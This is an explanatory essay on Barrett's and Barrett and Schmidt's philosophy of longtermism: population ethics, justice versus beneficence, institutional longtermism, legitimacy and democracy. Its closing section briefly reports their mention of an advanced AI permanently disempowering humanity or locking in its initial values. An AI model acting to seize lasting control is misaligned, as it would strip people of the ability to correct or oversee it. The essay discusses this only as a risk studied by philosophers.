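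Some philosophers deny that there is any such loss. Jan Narveson wrote that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Suppose everyone alive freely decided to have no children. Nobody would die early or have their rights violated. Followers of Narveson can say that nothing bad has happened, or at least nothing bad for people who never come to exist, but Barrett has to say that something of enormous value has been lost.

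Barrett's reply depends on what "neutral" means. It might mean that adding a happy person leaves the world exactly as good as before. Suppose world B has the same people as world A plus one person with a decent life, and world C is like B except that the extra person's life is wonderful. On this view, B and C are each as good as A, so they should be equally good. But C is better for one person and worse for nobody. Anyone who holds this view has to deny either that "better than" is transitive or that a change which benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

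Alternatively, "neutral" might mean that the worlds with and without the extra person are not comparable. In that case, a policy that harms existing people somewhat makes things worse on its own, but the same policy combined with the creation of a happy person can be neither better nor worse than doing nothing. Barrett finds it bizarre that a supposedly neutral addition could cancel a real harm. Barrett also thinks it implausible that we should be neutral between a world full of very happy people, a world with a few people whose lives are barely adequate, and an empty world.

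These are serious problems for neutrality, though some philosophers would rather accept one of them than agree that the living should make large sacrifices to create happy strangers. Barrett describes the arguments as suggestive and admits that the issues are extremely complicated. Most of the case depends on these arguments, because if neutrality is right, the 10^14 lives don't count and extinction is bad mainly for people alive when it happens.

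Justice to people alive now might be enough to require governments to prevent extinction. The better argument for this is that extinction would usually kill everyone alive, which plainly harms them, and governments owe it to their citizens to prevent that. Another argument, from Samuel Scheffler, is that people have an interest in what happens after they die, because much of what they value depends on later generations. Barrett agrees that this matters a little, but doubts that it matters enough to explain why extinction would be so bad.

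Barrett has several answers. Some kinds of extinction wouldn't harm the last generation much. Justice may also require only that governments keep each generation's risk to a tolerable level, and a risk that is tolerable for one generation may be far too high once we count all the later ones. The benefit of reducing the risk is also much larger when we count future people. A policy that reduces the probability of extinction by one in a million saves, in expectation, 8,000 of the 8 billion people now living and 100 million of 10^14 future people.

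At $10 million each, the 8,000 lives alone are worth $80 billion, which would justify a great deal of spending. Barrett and Schmidt cite an argument by Shulman and Thornley that most measures against extinction pass the ordinary cost-benefit tests of rich countries even if only people alive now count. For many practical purposes, then, it may not matter whether justice can account for the whole loss.

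The choice between justice and beneficence matters more for what Barrett calls fail-safes, which would stop a near-extinction from becoming a complete one, because here it could change what a government does. A catastrophe that killed 99% of 8 billion people would leave 80 million alive. Saving them would be a huge achievement, but they are only 1% of the lives at risk, and a government thinking of its own citizens might reasonably spend its money on preventing the catastrophe instead. If the survivors could rebuild, however, nearly all future lives would depend on saving them.

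### A duty to promote justice

In their later essay, Barrett and Schmidt consider a different way for justice to take account of the far future. They imagine a button that would end injustice in a distant country, or prevent it in the distant future. It seems you ought to press it, whether or not you owe anything to the people it would help. If so, there is an undirected duty to promote justice as well as directed duties to treat people justly. Rawls accepted a similar "natural duty" to support just institutions. And if more justice is better than less, the duty may apply mostly to future people, since there may be so many of them.

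This avoids the requirement that someone be able to complain, but it creates a puzzle about extinction. Some philosophers think injustice is the basic idea and justice is only its absence. The duty would then be to prevent injustice, and extinction would prevent all of it. If 1% of 10^14 future people were going to suffer injustice, extinction would spare a trillion victims. Barrett and Schmidt point out that other duties could outweigh this one, so it wouldn't follow that anyone should hasten extinction. But they expect most readers to find it hard to accept that there is even a weak reason to do so.

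Suppose instead that justice is good in itself and we should produce as much of it as possible. Then we have a reason to create more people so that there can be more justice among them. But nobody thinks India is more just than Norway simply because it has more people. Barrett and Schmidt leave the problem open.

One natural solution is to say that however many people exist, they should live justly. This removes the reason to hasten extinction and the reason to enlarge the population. It also implies that justice does not bear on whether there should be future people at all, as Barrett claimed in 2022.

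### How often beneficence wins

A defender of justice may still say that poverty, factory farming and extinction are exceptions because their stakes are extremely high, while most government decisions, such as how courts hear evidence or how schools admit pupils, put few lives at risk. An obvious answer is that governments can move money between purposes. A government that spends $10 million on legal aid could instead save about 2,000 lives abroad, so the stakes for beneficence are high in almost any budget decision.

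But this answer may prove too much. If the alternative is always 2,000 lives, hardly any domestic spending on justice could be justified, and Barrett doesn't go that far. In one example, a government can either pay reparations to people whose ancestors suffered an injustice or fund institutions that would do vastly more good for people with no such claim. Barrett calls it an interesting question what the government should do, and denies that beneficence obviously takes priority. Deciding would require some idea of how much welfare is worth giving up to repair a given injustice. Barrett doesn't say how much, and argues only that philosophers have to make the comparison and can't assume beforehand that justice takes priority.

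## Judging institutions by their long-term effects

If the good institutions do matters as well as their justice, and most of the people they could affect are not yet alive, a society may have to judge its institutions partly by their effects in the distant future. This view is called institutional longtermism. Barrett and Schmidt softened it from "a key moral priority" to the view that people should "often give significant weight" to institutions' "expected long-term effects".

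The later version is easier to accept. A consideration can carry significant weight and still be outweighed by others most of the time, which presumably isn't true of a key priority. The word "often" allows for some institutions for which the distant future hardly matters. Barrett and Schmidt use "expected" broadly enough to include methods that ignore tiny chances, so accepting the claim doesn't require multiplying benefits by their probabilities. They don't say how much weight is significant, but they do say that any version of longtermism requires much more concern for the distant future than existing institutions show.

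### Why institutions might matter for so long

The empirical case starts with the scale of institutions. The US federal budget for 2022 came to about $6 trillion, and the Chinese Communist Party rules about 1.4 billion people. Institutions also have broad effects. A competent and honest government will probably cope better with a pandemic, a war or a changing climate than one that exists to enrich a small elite, so reformers can improve government without knowing which of these is coming.

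Institutions also last. The US Constitution still constrains American politics, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions that colonizers installed. Barrett and Schmidt borrow an explanation from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that inclusive economies tend to produce inclusive politics, which in turn keep the economy inclusive. Where a few people extract most of the wealth, they can use it to capture political power and protect their position. New technology might also make institutions more powerful, wider-reaching and harder to remove.

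The claim that institutions have lasting effects is more plausible than the claim that anyone can choose institutions for those effects. The evidence comes from looking back at institutions that lasted, and Barrett and Schmidt themselves cite critical reviews of research that traces present conditions to causes hundreds or thousands of years old. Barrett's own argument against ideal theory, that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of reform, adds to the doubt that anyone can choose institutions this way.

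The best answer to the difficulty of predicting the future is that some reforms would help in many possible futures. A reformer can expect a less corrupt government to handle the next century's crises better without forecasting what those crises will be. But this reasoning supports fairly general recommendations, and people who care only about the present would also accept many of them.

### Objections that trouble individuals more

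Barrett and Schmidt argue that four familiar objections are weaker against longtermism about institutions than against longtermism about individuals. One objection is that a single person often makes no difference to a problem that only many people can solve. Institutions exist partly to coordinate people on such problems, although countries can still fail to cooperate.

Another is fanaticism, which Barrett later argued against. In Barrett and Schmidt's example, someone who maximizes expected value must prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion lives (10^15 × 10^-12 = 1,000 in expectation) to saving 100 for certain. An individual donor trying to influence the distant future may face a choice like this, but a government usually has a much better chance of making a difference.

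How much better institutional longtermism handles this problem depends on the policy. If a law lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million, there is still only a one-in-a-million chance that it prevents extinction. In 2022 Barrett and Schmidt wrote that institutional longtermism "largely avoids" the problem. In the later chapter they wrote that it "can often avoid" the problem, which seems closer to the truth.

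The third objection is that longtermism demands too much. Individuals need room for their own projects. A government has no private life to give up, but its taxpayers would bear the burden if it spent a large share of their income on the far future. Barrett and Schmidt reply that institutions can spread the burden and use money more efficiently, and they claim only that the problem is worse for individuals. Their answer on partiality is more convincing. Parents may favour their own children, but as Goodin argues, legislators shouldn't favour their own friends and relatives when they write laws. Barrett and Schmidt leave open whether legislators may favour their own citizens over everyone else.

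In 2022, Barrett and Schmidt raised the further difficulty that somebody has to build these institutions. A campaigner who spends ten years lobbying for a commissioner for future generations makes a large personal sacrifice for a small chance of success, so some of the objections apply again. If those objections are sound, institutional longtermism could be true even though few people have any duty to act on it.

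### How far ahead to look

Barrett and Schmidt distinguish medium longtermism, which concerns the next few thousand years, from full longtermism, which concerns the next millions or billions. The economist Tyler Cowen favours something like the medium view because he thinks humanity probably won't survive much longer than a few thousand years.

The full view depends heavily on preventing extinction, the one effect that will almost certainly last forever. But preventing extinction now achieves little in the very long run if humanity is likely to go extinct soon afterwards. If this century's risk is p and each later century's is q, the expected number of centuries humanity survives, counting this one, is (1 − p)/q. When both risks are one in ten, a government that removed all of this century's risk would raise that number only from nine to ten. If this century's risk is still one in ten but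 each later century's is one in 10,000, removing this century's risk would raise it from 9,000 to 10,000.

Full longtermists therefore need the time of perils hypothesis, that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. They also need to show that a future with more happy people is better. Medium longtermists need neither assumption, because some institutions could improve the lives of people who will exist anyway. Barrett and Schmidt think the medium version is plausible and the full version much more open to dispute.

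Barrett and Schmidt also distinguish urgent reform from patient reform. Urgent reformers want to set up good institutions as soon as possible, such as an agency that prepares for engineered pandemics. Their approach makes most sense if people today have unusual influence over the future. Patient reformers want good institutions eventually, and one way to pursue them is Barrett's proposal to make institutions better at improving themselves. Barrett and Schmidt encourage both, but the two can conflict, because urgent reformers have reason to make safeguards hard to repeal, while patient reformers want to be able to correct mistakes.

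### The stakes-sensitivity argument

Someone could accept all of this and still think that political values such as legitimacy and democracy matter more. Barrett and Schmidt adapt an argument from Greaves and MacAskill that challenges this view:

- **Premise A:** When the amount of good at stake is very large, consequences largely outweigh other moral considerations.
- **Premise B:** The amount of good at stake is very large when people choose among institutions that significantly affect the expected long-term future.
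- **Conclusion:** Consequences largely determine which of those institutions people should choose.

Premise A draws support from emergencies. During a war or a natural disaster, governments may do things that would normally be wrong, because many lives depend on it. Emergencies normally end, but if premise B is true, a government that thinks about the distant future is always in one, and it is less obvious that ordinary moral limits should give way permanently. Mogensen argues in *Staking Our Future* that there are strong grounds for rejecting the general principle behind premise A.

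In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran uses contractualism to attack the argument. Contractualism is the theory that people should act on principles nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only because of what it does to them, and one has to compare their complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. Saving one person from death therefore comes before sparing a hundred people a headache.

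Curran imagines 100 million people who each have a 0.005% chance of developing a fatal disease, and a man, Arthur, who already has it. There is enough money to protect the group or cure Arthur, but not both. Protecting the group would save 5,000 lives in expectation. But Arthur has by far the strongest complaint, because he faces almost certain death without the cure, while each member of the group would lose only a 0.005% chance of being saved.

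One could reply that about 5,000 people in the group will die, each with as strong a complaint as Arthur, but Curran points out that this works only if each person's risk is independent of the others'. An asteroid that threatens 100 million people will kill all of them or none, so the complaints to set against Arthur's are 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.995%, rather than 5,000 undiscounted ones.

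This looks like a reason to reject contractualism, because it also seems to rule out protecting a city of ten million from a volcano with a 0.05% chance of erupting when a government could cure one dying patient instead. Curran admits that this would be hard to accept, but she argues that governments can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, since natural disasters are frequent enough that the programme should eventually save somebody.

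That answer may help Barrett and Schmidt too, because an institution is more like a programme than a single gamble. A public health agency that lasts 300 years will face many epidemics and can expect to save people in most generations. Extinction can happen only once, so Curran's argument is a much bigger problem for full longtermism than for the medium kind.

Critics can also resist the argument by denying that distant future people have the same moral status as people alive now. Floris (2026) argues that this view rules out strong longtermism but is compatible with a moderate version, which is all that "significant weight" requires. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds has more serious drawbacks than accepting it, and thinks critics would do better to appeal to facts about the world.

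As MINT Lab's *The scope of longtermism by David Thorstad* notes, Thorstad's target is "swamping" longtermism, which applies where the expected long-term benefits of the best option far exceed any short-term benefits available. Thorstad argues that such options are rare because the probability of a large effect tends to fall quickly as the effect gets larger, and because an action's possible good and bad effects on the distant future tend to cancel out. If he is right, premise B applies to fewer institutions than it first seems. It might apply to asteroid detection, but probably not to most family law. Institutional longtermism could survive this, since long-term effects can carry significant weight without outweighing everything else, but it might have to weaken its "often" to "sometimes".

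### Legitimacy and public justification

Equality and freedom conflict with longtermism less than one might expect, because people who value them have reason to want them for future generations too. Greater equality may also make it harder for elites to capture political institutions, though Cowen thinks economic growth matters far more in the long run because it compounds. Nick Bostrom has asked whether preventing catastrophe might one day require global surveillance, which would severely restrict freedom. But free societies are less likely to entrench mistaken values permanently. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) concludes that concern for the far future is a reason to adapt existing liberal institutions instead of inventing radical new ones.

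Legitimacy, the right to rule, is harder to reconcile with longtermism. The usual theories base it on the consent of the governed, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that the state can justify to all reasonable citizens, but most citizens don't share longtermist priorities. Legitimacy also limits what a government may do now, so a government can't excuse its absence by promising more legitimacy later.

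Barrett and Schmidt consider Ross Mittiga's argument that an emergency such as climate change can make normally illegitimate powers legitimate. Longtermists might extend this argument to every serious threat to the distant future. Barrett and Schmidt doubt many people would agree, since a state can lose its legitimacy by behaving very badly but can't gain it just by doing enough good. They add that a permanent state of emergency should worry longtermists in particular, because it could lead to lasting tyranny.

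Perhaps states also have to be legitimate in the eyes of future people. Tyler John argues that the reasons rulers must answer to the people they rule also apply between generations. Ludvig Beckman disagrees, because future people can repeal the laws they inherit and so the present government doesn't rule them. His argument seems right for ordinary laws but is less convincing for laws that are very hard to repeal, which are the ones an urgent longtermist is most likely to want.

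In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (2024), Barrett and Schmidt ask what governments should do when nobody can be sure which moral theory is correct. Their method is to score each option according to each theory, multiply each score by the probability that the theory is right, and choose the option with the highest total.

In one example, everyone agrees that having no law would be a disaster. Law 1 is acceptable on both of two moral views, Law 2 is great on one view and disastrous on the other, and Law 3 is the reverse. Suppose an acceptable law scores 5, a great one 10 and a disastrous one −100, and each view has a 50% chance of being right. Laws 2 and 3 then each have an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, while Law 1 scores 5. The government should choose Law 1, which is also the only law it can justify to everyone.

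Public justification is therefore a good way to avoid moral disasters, at least when each person need only consider a law better than no law. It also has support because a reasonable person's objection is some evidence that a law is wrong, and because many moral theories include a presumption against coercion, while no plausible theory includes one in favour of it.

The exceptions concern groups whose moral importance is disputed, such as animals and far-future people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that far-future people matter to whether a law is justified. The law scores 1,000 if they matter and −10 if they don't. Its expected score is 100 − 9 = 91, so the government should pass it despite reasonable objections. Barrett and Schmidt refuse to solve this problem by calling the objectors unreasonable, because philosophers defend the same views in serious academic debates.

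Barrett holds that public justification matters a great deal but should not override very high stakes. It counts for more when more people object to a law or when they object more strongly. This view is more cautious than premise A because a government has to show that the stakes are high enough to outweigh the objections.

A familiar weakness of this calculation is that a theory almost nobody believes could determine what everyone must do. If the 10% were one in a million and the 1,000 were a trillion, the law would score about a million. Barrett and Schmidt refer to theories that deserve "significant credence", and Barrett's later opposition to fanaticism suggests that he would ignore the most improbable ones. But they don't say how probable a theory must be to count. They also assume that scores from different moral theories are comparable, which they admit is controversial.

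Valerie Soon draws a different lesson from moral disagreement in "What We Owe the Future Is Not Ours Alone to Give" (2026). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, Soon argues that a society which moves resources towards the far future should justify this to the people alive now who would lose by it. Barrett and Schmidt allow very high stakes to outweigh reasonable objections, but Soon thinks people can reasonably disagree about how high the stakes are. Suppose a government cuts disability benefits to pay for research on a danger 500 years away. If the claimants have good reason to doubt that trillions of lives depend on the research, citing that number does little to justify the cut to them. Soon's view seems strongest in cases like this, where people in need lose a lot. It has less force against a small tax that everyone pays.

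Shulman and Thornley would avoid most such conflicts. In their chapter, they argue that democratic governments can't base policy on strong longtermism, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They think policy based on ordinary cost-benefit tests would reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much. If so, institutional longtermism makes less difference to government budgets than the size of the future suggests. It would still matter for projects whose benefits come mostly after everyone now alive is dead, and for the design of institutions meant to last.

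### Democracy

John Halstead argues that nearly every theory of democracy allows very high stakes to outweigh the value of democratic procedures. If Halstead and premise B are right, the case for democracy depends mainly on its results whenever the distant future is at stake. Barrett and Schmidt think those results are fairly encouraging. Democracies seem to fight one another less, and their economies may grow faster. The only systematic attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals finds a strong positive correlation with democracy. Wealth might explain part of that correlation, but authoritarian governments have a poor environmental record, which is a reason against relying on them to pursue such goals.

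Voters may still be bad at judging long-term policy. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, majorities do better than individuals if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 1,001 voters, the majority is right about 74% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 26% of the time if each is right 49% of the time. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that if experts are hardly better than anyone else at predicting the distant future, this may be a reason to rely on a diverse public. That is true only if the public does better than chance, because a majority of people who are guessing is no more likely to be right than any one of them.

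Gregory and Maheshwari argue in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that institutional longtermism is incompatible with democracy. They think even the moderate version requires permanent institutions, irreversible decisions, rule by experts, protection from voters, and priority for future people over present ones. Each of these replaces something essential to democracy, such as regular elections or the freedom of a later majority to change course.

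This overstates Barrett and Schmidt's commitments. Giving long-term effects significant weight doesn't mean always putting future people's interests first, and Barrett's account of reform treats irreversibility as a drawback. A commissioner who advises parliament on behalf of future generations would leave voters in charge. But Gregory and Maheshwari identify a real problem for urgent reform. If voters can abolish a safeguard in the next recession, it may not last long enough to protect anyone in the distant future, but if they can't, the present generation has taken the decision away from the people it meant to help.

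Another question is who belongs to the electorate. If everyone affected by a decision should have a say, or at least a representative, then future people seem to qualify, and existing democracies exclude most of the people they should include. One difficulty is that today's decisions also determine which people will exist. Barrett and Schmidt don't settle the matter, and it is hard to see how a representative could know what people in a thousand years will want.

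### What Barrett has written about AI

Barrett's published remarks on artificial intelligence are brief, and nearly all come from the work with Schmidt. Barrett and Schmidt list AI with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as a possible cause of human extinction. They also mention the possibility of an advanced AI permanently disempowering humanity.

They discuss lasting control in slightly more detail. Following Bryan Caplan, they suggest that AI surveillance and life-extending technology together might let dictators hold power for a very long time. Following MacAskill, they suggest that an artificial general intelligence might become so powerful that its initial goals or values would last indefinitely. They conclude that it would be crucial to have good institutions and values before that happened.

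Barrett and Schmidt recommend AI governance as a subject to which political philosophers could contribute. They note that work on AI safety might also prevent present injustices, such as discrimination by algorithms, and that it probably requires international action. They leave open whether longtermists should want more centralized international authority, which might itself make lasting tyranny more likely.

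Barrett appears to have published no detailed position on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His Vanderbilt University profile lists no papers about AI.
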